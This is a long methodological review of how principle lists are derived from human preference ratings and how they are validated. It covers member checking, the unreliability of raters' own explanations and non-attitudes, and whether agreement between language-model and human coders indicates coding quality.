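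Both papers reply that a correlation can matter whatever its cause, because a model trained on the ratings may learn it. Movva and colleagues tested this with the Arena users' votes against refusals. A reward model trained on the original ratings was right on 8.9 percent of a set of safety questions, where guessing would be right on 25 percent. They then reversed the ratings on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again, and it was right on 46.2 percent. The users may have disliked being lectured, or they may have wanted the harmful content, but in either case the model had learned from the original ratings to prefer unsafe answers.

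This reply is convincing, but it supports a different conclusion from the one in step 5. It shows that a principle can describe what a model will learn from the ratings, which may be all a developer checking training data needs. It doesn't show what the raters value, and whether a model learns a pattern has to be tested for each one. Movva and colleagues ran the experiment for refusals, but for sustainability they only warn that a model might learn the wrong lesson.

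A harmful principle that predicts the ratings is a reason to inspect those ratings, but Findeis and colleagues caution that a list with no harmful principles doesn't show that the data are free of bias. They also worry that when a principle appears to describe a demographic group, it could be one of many that fit the ratings, and someone could pick the least flattering one to support a prejudice. Their software displays a warning about such misreadings every time it generates a list.

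## Do the principles match the reasons raters give?

A principle list can predict ratings without describing why people gave them, so an obvious next step is to ask the raters. Qualitative researchers do something similar in member checking, where they take their findings back to the people they studied and ask whether these match their experience.

### Taking findings back to participants

A member check can cover one person's account or a finding about many people. For one person's account, *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* suggests asking after the interview, "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?" For a broader finding, it suggests asking participants whether they recognize their own experience in it.

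A researcher could ask raters both questions. The researcher could show a rater the two answers about the rusty pan and ask whether the oven temperature was the reason for choosing B, or show the rater the whole list of principles and ask whether it describes how they choose.

Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, report a check of the second kind with villagers around a national park in Vietnam. In earlier fieldwork they had identified nine pressures that might push residents to break conservation rules. They returned with pictures of the pressures, ordered by how often people had mentioned them, and asked villagers to reorder them by importance and name any that were missing. The same exercise would suit principle lists, because ranking by net correct votes favors principles that apply often, while raters could say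 which ones matter most to them. Of the 88 people in the sessions, 52 were new to the project, so they could judge whether the findings fit their community but not whether the researchers had understood the original interviews.

One criticism of member checking, made in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, is that participants are often unprepared to judge findings that researchers have anonymized, combined and taken out of context. Principle lists are findings of this kind, and someone who rated 20 pairs can't know what holds across 10,000. In *‘Because my brain isn’t as active as it should be’*, a study of people with a progressive brain disease, the researchers worried that participants would misremember their original accounts or would have changed their minds, so they presented the findings to support groups for people with the same condition instead. *The intersection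 between logical empiricism and qualitative nursing research* reports a more fundamental objection, that people's perspectives keep changing, so there may be no stable truth for them to confirm.

No published study appears to have had raters judge the principles derived from their own ratings. Researchers have instead compared principles with reasons that raters wrote down, or asked other people to judge the principles.

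### Comparing features with written explanations

Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues didn't use these explanations to find or describe features, so they are an independent check. For each of 5,000 random pairs of answers, the researchers gave a language model the rater's explanation and descriptions of the four features active in that pair. These features were the main differences the autoencoder had detected between the two answers. The model judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the four features in 60.4 percent of pairs, compared with 33.3 percent when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

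The second figure is a chance baseline, and it is rather high. If all four features are equally likely to match the rater's explanation and do so independently, the two results imply a match rate of about 21 percent for a single active feature and 10 percent for an inactive one. An active feature was therefore about twice as likely as an inactive one to come up in the explanation, but was still absent most of the time.

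Some matches are exact. One rater chose a bike route because "the list format helps me better read" it, and the active feature described itemized lists. In another case, the user wanted a plot outline, and the preferred answer gave the length of each act in minutes. The rater praised the answer's structure, but the feature's description was about time management. The feature reflected a real property of the text that the rater didn't mention.

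The test also ignores the direction of a preference. A language model decided every match, and under its instructions, praise for a discussion of AI counts as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". Reversing every preference on the list would therefore leave the score unchanged. The features also did not have to predict the ratings, since an active feature is only one on which the two answers differ. The result is good evidence that the autoencoder finds differences that raters notice, but it provides little evidence of which way those differences influenced them. The figures also depend on how loosely the language model interpreted the explanations.

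The three outside machine learning researchers who found all 47 predictive features interpretable and 41 helpful had a different task. For each feature, they answered yes or no to whether it would help them understand what people prefer and whether they could easily tell if an answer had it. A feature counted as helpful or interpretable if at least two of the three said yes to that question. Movva and colleagues call this a "sniff test", which seems right, because a description can sound helpful and be wrong.

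Neither test included principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, so it is unclear whether those principles or the features found by Movva and colleagues come closer to raters' stated reasons. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods only on prediction. When they tested each method separately, 43 of their own top 50 features were statistically significant, against 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The broader wording of those principles might help them in a matching test, because many explanations would loosely fit a principle about "creativity and clarity".

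### Whole lists and single principles

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people online to judge principles directly, using two lists of ten. One list came from Grounded Constitutional AI and the other from their own rerun of Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). In the first survey, 51 people saw both lists in random order. They said which list they personally preferred and which they preferred for governing AI in the United States, then scored each list from 1 to 5 on three other qualities.

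| Question | Grounded list ahead | ICAI list ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preference for governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The grounded list came out ahead on every question, though on the last two only about half the participants scored it higher.

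The other 50 people each rated six principles individually, three from each list, and the advantage disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.57 out of 5 for the ICAI principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones, a difference within the margin of error. The ICAI principles had slightly higher averages on all nine measures, but Bell and colleagues report a significant difference only on fairness. By their printed margins, the difference on resistance to distortion is also narrowly significant.

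This is probably partly because single principles are hard to disagree with. Few people object to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", and when most scores are near the top of the scale, there is little room for differences. When people choose between two lists, they have to weigh small differences that a rating scale hides.

ICAI's list also omits truth, harm and bias, all of which the grounded list covers. Its principles are almost entirely about clear, structured and detailed answers, and two are near duplicates about detail. People who see one principle at a time can't notice gaps or repetition. Factual accuracy was the most common theme in participants' explanations of their personal preference, appearing in 19 of 51, yet it ranked only tenth of the 20 principles when people rated them singly. A member check done this way could therefore approve every item on a list that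 omits what people care about most. Asking what is missing, as Rakowski and colleagues did, would help.

None of ICAI's ten principles mentions accuracy, although the original raters often cited it. Bell and colleagues searched the raters' explanations in HelpSteer2, the preference dataset behind both lists, and found words related to factual accuracy in 25 percent of them. ICAI used the same pairs without the explanations. Keyword counts are crude, but a reason that common should probably appear in a list of ten.

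However, the survey doesn't show that the grounded list describes the ratings better. Half of the list's principles came from general statements of values in the PRISM survey, where words about fairness appeared in 11.5 percent of statements, compared with 0.7 percent of HelpSteer2 explanations. The list's popularity may come mostly from that half. Comparing ICAI with a list built only from raters' explanations would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the value statements.

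Participants also said which list they would want an AI to follow, but their preferred list may not be the one that best describes a set of ratings. For example, the bias study's principle about "overly lengthy" answers may describe many ratings accurately, even though few people would choose it as a rule for AI.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

All of this assumes that raters can report why they chose an answer. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they cited differences in quality that didn't exist.

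Wu ran a similar test with preference pairs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants pointed out only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that said Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

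People may still have noticed some of the swaps they didn't point out. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation mentioned it, and nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterward. Some people also gave reasons that fit their original choice, which suggests they remembered it. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing ratings only 56 percent of the time, and it is easier to defend the other answer when neither seemed much better. Still, the experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make, and Wu found that these explanations were no different from ordinary ones in length or timing.

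Comparing a principle with the reasons raters give therefore can't confirm or refute it. If the ratings favor longer answers but no rater mentions length, length may still have influenced them, as position influenced the shoppers. If a rater and a model give the same reason for a choice, both may have looked at the two texts and picked out a plausible difference. For the pan answers, both might mention the oven temperature even if the rater had skimmed the page and liked the numbering.

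Raters' explanations can still suggest candidate principles that their choices alone would not reveal, such as the dismissive tone in the "flurk" example. A researcher can then test a candidate, for example by removing the oven temperature from answer B and seeing whether raters still choose it. It would also make sense to include decoys in a member check, such as principles from another dataset. If raters accept the decoys as readily as the real principles, their approval is little evidence that the real principles match their reasons.

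### Is there a preference to describe?

Raters could fail to give a good reason for a rating because they didn't have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave quite different answers. Researchers call a response with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude.

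Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | How they identified it | Example, with one rater's scores | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The content gives no plausible basis for a preference | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
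| Constructed preference, formed on the spot | Several reasonable standards conflict | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | A score makes no sense for the content, so the rater was probably confused or inattentive | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The topic involves values, and the scores are moderate | Agreement with a statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 2% |

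The 57 percent is the share of non-attitudes among 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings, not among all ratings. The full set had 683 pairs of near-identical items, with both items in a pair scored by the same person. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (20 percent), and the researchers classified 44 of those. The 25 non-attitudes they found are less than 4 percent of the 683 pairs, but the share could be higher because they classified only a third of the inconsistent pairs.

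The categories also depend heavily on judgment. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up as non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider this evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they had already decided that greetings offer no basis for a preference, so the result follows largely from the definition. The "Hello" scores may also reflect the quality of the other replies, since PRISM raters compared several models' answers at once. A plain greeting might deserve a higher score next to three bad replies than next to three good ones.

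A second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, gives figures closer to a base rate. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 17 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as constructed preferences. In four other pairs, one request was clearly worse by their criteria, but 8 percent of the paired scores put the milder one at least 15 points higher, which they interpret as likely non-attitudes. These percentages come from only seven pairs of requests and could easily be different for other content.

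### What unreliable ratings do to a list

If raters don't repeat their own choices, no list can predict those choices perfectly. Suppose a rater who sees the same pairs again makes the same choice on a share r of them, and the second choice isn't influenced by memory of the first. The accuracy of the best possible list then falls within these limits:

$$r \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

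If a rater repeats 80 percent of their choices, the maximum accuracy is between 80 and 89 percent. It is 80 percent if the rater is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and 89 percent if the rater is equally unsure about every pair.

The same limits apply to ratings from a pool of people, where r is the agreement between two of them. Wu cites 63 percent agreement between researchers and raters in HH-RLHF. If both groups were typical of one pool, even a perfect list would match no more than about 75 percent of the ratings. A list that scores 65 percent would then be much better than it seems. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in most widely used datasets, no one rates the same item twice, so researchers usually can't tell how much of a list's error comes from the raters' own inconsistency.

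Unreliable ratings also make good principles look weaker. If 30 percent of ratings are random, with either answer equally likely, a principle that is right on 70 percent of the others will appear right on only 64 percent overall. That would put it in the range where ICAI+ rewrites principles, even though nothing is wrong with its wording.

Random errors pull every principle's score toward 50 percent, which mostly lowers the scores without changing which principles are on the list. Wu's experiments with reward models support this. Randomly reversing 10 percent of the training ratings lowered accuracy on unaltered test ratings by less than one percentage point. With 30 percent reversed, the smaller of two models was still right more than 61 percent of the time.

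Systematic errors are more serious because a method can record them as preferences. Two PluriHarms requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The one that mentioned "ignoring alarms" had an average harm score of 80, compared with 65 for the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. A discoverer could turn this difference into a principle about alarms. The principle would predict the ratings, but it would describe a reaction to wording that few raters would defend if they saw the requests side by side.

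Removing inconsistent raters can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who consider everything harmful. The remaining ratings could be more reliable but represent only the strictest raters.

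### Principles that no rater holds

Even perfectly consistent raters can produce a misleading list when researchers pool their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could repeat every choice exactly, so checking each rater's consistency would not reveal the difference.

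Suppose one rater cares only about exact settings and another only about friendliness. For the rusty pan question, both choose answer B, which gives the oven temperature and wishes the user luck. A model might explain their choices with the principle "select the answer that is specific and friendly". This fits both ratings, but neither rater holds that principle. The problem would show only if they compared a specific but curt answer with a vague but warm one, because they would then disagree.

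Pooling raters can also hide a minority's preference. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate effect of each feature for each rater in Community Alignment. Raters overall strongly prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent prefer paragraphs. Adjusting the predictions for this one preference improved the AUC by at most 1.1 percentage points, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy might miss the disagreement.

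Movva and colleagues say that answers about sustainability did poorly mainly because they were off topic. But in the same analysis, the size of the effect also varied significantly with raters' politics and country, so the raters' values may have played some part.

Rewritten principles with exceptions are especially vulnerable to this problem. In PRISM and Community Alignment, raters start their own conversations, so different topics tend to come from different people. If the people who asked about recipes happen to like short answers on any topic, a model could write "select the more detailed answer, unless the request is about cooking". The exception would look like a preference about recipes when it is a difference between raters. Researchers would need the same people to rate answers about cooking and other topics to tell which it is.

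## Is agreement with human coders the right test?

Raters often misreport why they chose an answer, but people can still check whether a model applies a principle or a code correctly. The standard test in qualitative research is now to compare the model's coding with a person's and trust the model if the two agree, which assumes that the person is right.

### The usual workflow

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example. It covers 214 chatbots that 87 educators built during an online course, and the 17,407 messages in people's conversations with them. Two authors separately coded a tenth of the data with a draft codebook, settled their disagreements, then revised the codebook and froze it. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 code this first sample three times and noted which labels changed. The model then coded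 all the data, using a definition, examples and exclusion rules for each code. Afterward, one person checked a tenth of the model's labels, including extra cases of rare or unstable codes.

| What they coded | Kappa, two people | Kappa, person and model |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limits and ethics in a chatbot's instructions | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Prompt-writing techniques | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| How thoroughly the builder tested the chatbot | 0.93 | 0.89 |
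| Individual messages | 0.89 | 0.71 |

In the first two rows, the model agreed with a person more closely than two people agreed with each other. However, the two people were using the draft codebook, while the model had the version they revised after discussing their disagreements. The checking step can also inflate agreement if the person sees the model's label before deciding. The lower figure for individual messages matters more, because those labels identify adversarial messages, and one of the study's main findings is that builders left 74 percent of end users' adversarial use untested.

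A single agreement figure for a whole codebook can hide codes that a model can't apply. Wen, Clough and Paton (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, compared GPT-4o with human coders on three datasets from the Christian charity Tearfund. Kappa was 0.61 to 0.65 for themes and at least 0.91 for sentiment, but at most 0.01, no better than chance, for evaluating evidence of impact. A principle list could easily have good agreement on "more concise" and only chance agreement on "more practical". Researchers should therefore report agreement for each principle.

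Percentage agreement hides errors too. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), three medical students wrote 49 codes for a one-hour focus group, and GPT-4o decided whether each code applied to each of 48 excerpts. It agreed with the students on 96 percent of the 2,352 decisions, with a mean kappa of 0.71. But it applied a code only 151 times, and the students disagreed with 57 of those. If someone used the model's codes to look up passages, more than a third of the results would be wrong by the students' standard.

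GPT-4o did worse when it wrote its own codes for the same transcript. Two of the students judged 42 percent of its 137 codes unreasonable, and 21 of their own 49 codes had no counterpart among GPT-4o's. The test wasn't neutral, because the two judges had helped write the codebook used for comparison. The result is still a reason for caution about principle lists, because a model usually writes the principles as well as applying them. Checking the model's votes by hand would not test how well it writes principles.

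### A blind comparison of people and models

In the usual workflow, every disagreement with the human coders counts against the model. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested whether it should. Three trained people and five models applied the team's 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from schoolteachers, and an expert then judged their work without knowing which person or model had produced it.

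The human coders had calibrated their coding together over three rounds and had written the code definitions that the models received. The coders' code sets had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.52 with each other, but only 0.30 with the models' sets. By the usual standard, the models did considerably worse than the people.

The expert had a doctorate in education and experience as a schoolteacher, and had taken no part in the coding. In each of 855 comparisons, the expert saw one message and two sets of codes in random order, then chose the better set or judged both or neither adequate. In 555 of these comparisons, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of them, choosing the person's 265 times (51.5 percent) and the model's 250 times. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.537), and the 95 percent confidence interval for the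 person's share runs from 47 to 56 percent.

The expert is unlikely to have chosen at random. Random choices would also have produced an overall result near 50 percent, but the gap between the best and worst models is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

| Model | Overlap with people (Jaccard) | Share of decided comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
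| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The near tie between people and models therefore depends on which models the researchers included. The models would have won about 58 percent of decided comparisons with only the top two included, and about 39 percent with only the bottom two.

To rank all eight coders, Liu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each coder a score s so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

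$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Claude Opus scored highest at 0.351, just ahead of the best human coder at 0.288. That difference implies that Opus would win about 52 percent of decided comparisons, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini Flash and GPT-5.5 came next, followed by the other two human coders and then Claude Haiku. GPT-4o came last at −0.524, and Opus would beat it about 71 percent of the time. The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether the coder was a person or a model.

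The paper's title somewhat overstates its case. The three models that agreed most with the human coders were also the three that the expert ranked highest, so agreement did separate the better models from the worse ones. But it wrongly made even the best models look much worse at coding than people.

Agreement was less informative about individual codes. For codes that appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues counted how often the expert preferred the set with the code, and found four patterns.

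| Pattern | Example | Agreement (Jaccard) | Expert's support when a person applied it | When a model applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and models agree, and the expert supports both equally | Special Education (IEP) | 0.53, people and models | 64% | 64% |
| People agree with each other, but the expert prefers the models' coding | ELA Skills Development (English language arts) | 0.48, between people | 30% | 61% |
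| People and models disagree, and the expert prefers the models' coding | Inquiry and Deep Questions | 0.15, people and models | 23% | 65% |
| People and models disagree, and the expert prefers the people's coding | Tiered Scaffolding (support adjusted to students' levels) | Low, people and models | 86% | 27% |

The English language arts code is the most awkward case for the usual test. People agreed with each other on it about as well as they did on the codebook overall, yet the expert usually preferred the set without the code when a person had applied it and the set with it when a model had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people shared an overly narrow reading of the code. Tiered Scaffolding has the opposite problem, since the models tended to apply it where the expert saw no such teaching aim.

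These figures for individual codes are rough. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer contested comparisons, and a rate of 61 percent based on 18 comparisons has a margin of error of more than 20 points. The expert also chose between whole sets, so a code could gain support because of the other codes in its set.

Four of the models coded the messages a second time. Kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.871 to 0.995, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the models' disagreements with people reflect different interpretations rather than noise. That seems right for most of the disagreements, but the least stable model gave exactly the same set of codes in both runs for only 71 percent of messages, so some of them must be noise.

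The main limitation is the use of only one expert. A different expert might have sided with the human coders on English language arts, and agreement between experts can't be measured with only one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the study shows only that agreement and quality can diverge, not that the human coders were wrong. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* also reports that models and blinded human analysts performed comparably on a focus group transcript, so the near tie is probably not peculiar to this expert, but the conclusions about particular codes still need more judges.

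### Consistent models can still be wrong

Agreement with people doesn't show that a model's results are safe to use, just as disagreement doesn't show that the model is wrong. Where the errors fall matters as well as how many there are.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bengali hosts in Bangladesh discussed their hopes for their children. They compared human experts' codes with those of several models, including ChatGPT and versions of Llama. The models' errors depended on characteristics of the person interviewed, and analyses based on the models' codes could give quite different results from those based on the experts' codes.

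This can happen even when agreement is high. Suppose 500 refugees and 500 hosts are equally likely to mention university, but a model misses indirect references more often when refugees make them.

| | Refugees | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention university, by the experts' coding | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Mention university, by the model's coding | 90 (18%) | 135 (27%) |

If the model sometimes misses the code but never applies it wrongly, it agrees with the experts on 92.5 percent of interviews, and kappa is 0.81, which passes Krippendorff's stricter threshold. Yet a researcher who used the model's codes would falsely report that hosts mention university much more often than refugees do.

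Comparisons between preference datasets could be misleading for the same reason. *Feedback Forensics* reports that PRISM's raters favored politer answers while arena users hardly did. If a model recognized politeness less well in arena conversations, perhaps because they contain more code or slang, the two groups of raters could seem to differ even if they valued politeness equally. To rule this out, people would have to check the model's votes on each dataset separately.

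Ashwin and colleagues found that simpler models trained on high-quality human codes made smaller and less biased errors. Researchers could take this approach for an important principle by having people vote on several hundred pairs and training a small classifier on the votes, though this would be a lot of work for a list of 30 principles. The interviews were also an especially hard case, because the models had probably seen little text from this population. Ashwin and colleagues also treat the experts' codes as correct. If the experts applied different standards to refugees' and hosts' answers, some of the apparent bias in the models would come from the experts.

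A larger study, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), measured how often such errors change a conclusion. The researchers repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts for each task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions.

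They measure the overall risk of a wrong conclusion as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{missed effects} + \text{reversed effects}}{2}$$

The false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates are shares of those for which they do. GPT-4o's rates were 26.3, 31.7 and 4.3 percent, which gives a risk of 31 percent. The smallest models had a risk of about 50 percent, close to the 53 percent for labels assigned at random, so their labels were nearly worthless for this purpose.

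More accurate coding made wrong conclusions less likely but did not prevent them. In one task, Baumann and colleagues found that labels scoring 93 percent against the human ones (by weighted F1, a measure of accuracy) still had a 50 percent risk of leading to a wrong conclusion. Wrong conclusions were most common for effects near the threshold of significance, partly because a tiny change in the labels can move a p-value from 0.049 to 0.051, which Baumann and colleagues count as an error. But they also found high error rates far from the threshold, so borderline cases can't explain all the errors.

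Choosing among models and prompts makes the problem worse. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. A team that tried several combinations and published the most interesting principle list could report a false finding without meaning to.

Baumann and colleagues also report no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion from models' labels. They infer that high human agreement doesn't justify handing a task to a model. The advice is sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it. They had removed items on which annotators disagreed, and most tasks with a known alpha had an alpha of exactly 1. Only five had a lower alpha, which left little variation for detecting a correlation.

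Researchers usually code a sample by hand to check the model, then rely on the model's labels for everything else. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone reduced false positives to about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they combined human and model labels without a correction. With 1,000 human labels, overall risk fell to about 20 percent, lower than with any method that used a model.

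Small samples miss real effects. With 100 human votes on a principle, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the 57 percent that the principle about overly long answers achieved can't be distinguished from chance. Statistical methods can combine a small human sample with many model labels and keep false positives low, but they also missed many more real effects.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined a task closer to voting on principles. They had 21 models judge pairs of answers from three benchmarks, about 541,000 judgments in total, and compared the verdicts with existing labels. Some of the models also judged the same pairs several times. To measure position bias, they presented each pair in both orders and calculated how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50 percent.

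Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but also the largest position bias, 0.192. With the order swapped, an unbiased judge would pick each position equally often, but Qwen picked one of them about 69 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. High reliability doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable. It doesn't cause bias either. These two models were exceptions among the 16 with both measurements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as reliable (0.977) with a bias of only 0.038.

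Clifford and colleagues had six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, vote on principles. They swapped the order of the answers, which keeps position bias from systematically favoring one answer. Swapping would not help with a model that treats "more specific" as "longer", because the longer answer stays longer in either position.

Norman and colleagues also found that good agreement on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where experts chose the answer they preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A model that passes a check on votes about friendliness could still judge accuracy poorly.

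Their most prominent number warrants more caution. On MT-Bench, percentage agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every model, which they attribute to chance agreement. But if chance agreement were one third, as they assume for three possible verdicts, the best model's 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not the 0.51 they report. The percentages exclude pairs that people had called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them, so ties probably account for much of the gap.

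### Coding as interpretation

All of these studies assume that some codes are right and others wrong, though they differ on how to tell. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject that assumption for reflexive thematic analysis, the method they developed. In their view, a researcher creates themes by working closely with the material, drawing on what they know and who they are. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the researcher's engagement with the data as the analysis itself in this method. A second researcher would be expected to create different themes, and the difference would not count against either of them.

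On this view, agreement may show only that two coders have learned to code alike, so it isn't a mark of quality. The study of teachers' messages may be an example. Its coders spent three rounds aligning their interpretations, then agreed on a reading that the expert found too narrow. Those rounds raised their agreement, but may also have spread the narrow reading.

Braun and Clarke's objection is more serious for models than for human coders. If analysis consists of a researcher engaging with the material, handing the coding to a model removes the analysis, even if the model's codes match a person's perfectly. *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024) reports a related concern that reviewers increasingly judge interpretive research by the standards of positivism, roughly the view that the material contains facts any competent observer should find. The medical education study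 mixed the two approaches. Its coders followed a six-phase procedure from Braun and Clarke and discussed how their own experience affected their readings, but the researchers then accepted or rejected the model's coding according to whether kappa exceeded 0.60.

Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe (2020) defend agreement checks but don't claim that every study needs one. They argue that such checks encourage researchers to code systematically and explain their decisions clearly. Comparing codes also encourages reflexivity by giving a team a reason to discuss its assumptions, and it can help persuade readers who would distrust one person's reading. In this account, the benefit comes from discussing disagreements as well as from the agreement coefficient.

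This reply is convincing for a team of people but only partly carries over to models. When Xiao and colleagues' two coders disagreed, they discussed the cases and rewrote the codebook. A person who disagrees with a model's vote on "more professional" can also reread the pair and improve the wording. But researchers who only calculate and publish a kappa get the reassurance without the discussion that O'Connor and Joffe value.

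Reflexive researchers reject agreement between coders as the test of their work, but they still have to justify their interpretations. They are expected to explain how they reached their themes and support them with the material.

### Which tradition a principle list belongs to

People usually present a principle list as a fact about a dataset. A list might include the claim that raters chose the overly long answer in 57 percent of the pairs where one answer was longer than necessary. Any careful annotator who repeated the count should get about the same figure. If one got 48 percent, the apparent preference for length would disappear. Agreement is therefore a reasonable requirement for votes on principles, and Braun and Clarke's objection mostly doesn't apply to these votes.

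Writing and selecting the principles is closer to interpretation. Findeis and colleagues hand-picked the candidates that seemed to suggest a bias, and another team could have picked different ones without making a mistake. One person might describe a set of answers as "more thorough" and another as "long-winded", and both could identify the same pairs. Requiring two people or models to choose the same words would be too strict, but readers should know who chose the words and what they were looking for. When a model writes the list, the people who chose the model and wrote its prompts have to explain this.

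A principle list can't be excused from agreement tests as an interpretation if it is also used as a measurement. A researcher who presents a list as one informed reading of the ratings, meant to suggest questions, can defend it with examples. But a developer who relabels thousands of training pairs because a principle applies to them is using the votes as measurements, and needs to show that other annotators would vote similarly.

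Smart and colleagues faced this problem in their review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Five of them annotated the papers, two per paper. They published agreement figures but objected to the underlying assumption that "the raters are interchangeable, which we are not". They also said they did not claim to have developed an objective survey, and that some disagreements might come from annotators understanding the questions differently.

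That is a fair description of expert reading, but it weakens the percentages they report. They state that 79 percent of the papers neither define nor describe values, a question on which the annotators agreed 75 percent of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.22. They also report that 53 percent of papers treat values as static, although annotators agreed on this only 51 percent of the time. If the annotators aren't interchangeable, five different people might have produced quite different percentages. The review's quotations and arguments can stand as interpretation, but its percentages can't be defended that way.

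The choice of people matters just as much when they check a principle list. Three colleagues in one office might agree on which answer is "more respectful" while many of PRISM's international raters would disagree with them. A more informative check would recruit people from several of the groups the list describes, have them vote separately, and publish every vote instead of a consensus. Readers could then see whether the groups understand "respectful" differently, and which group's understanding the model's votes match.
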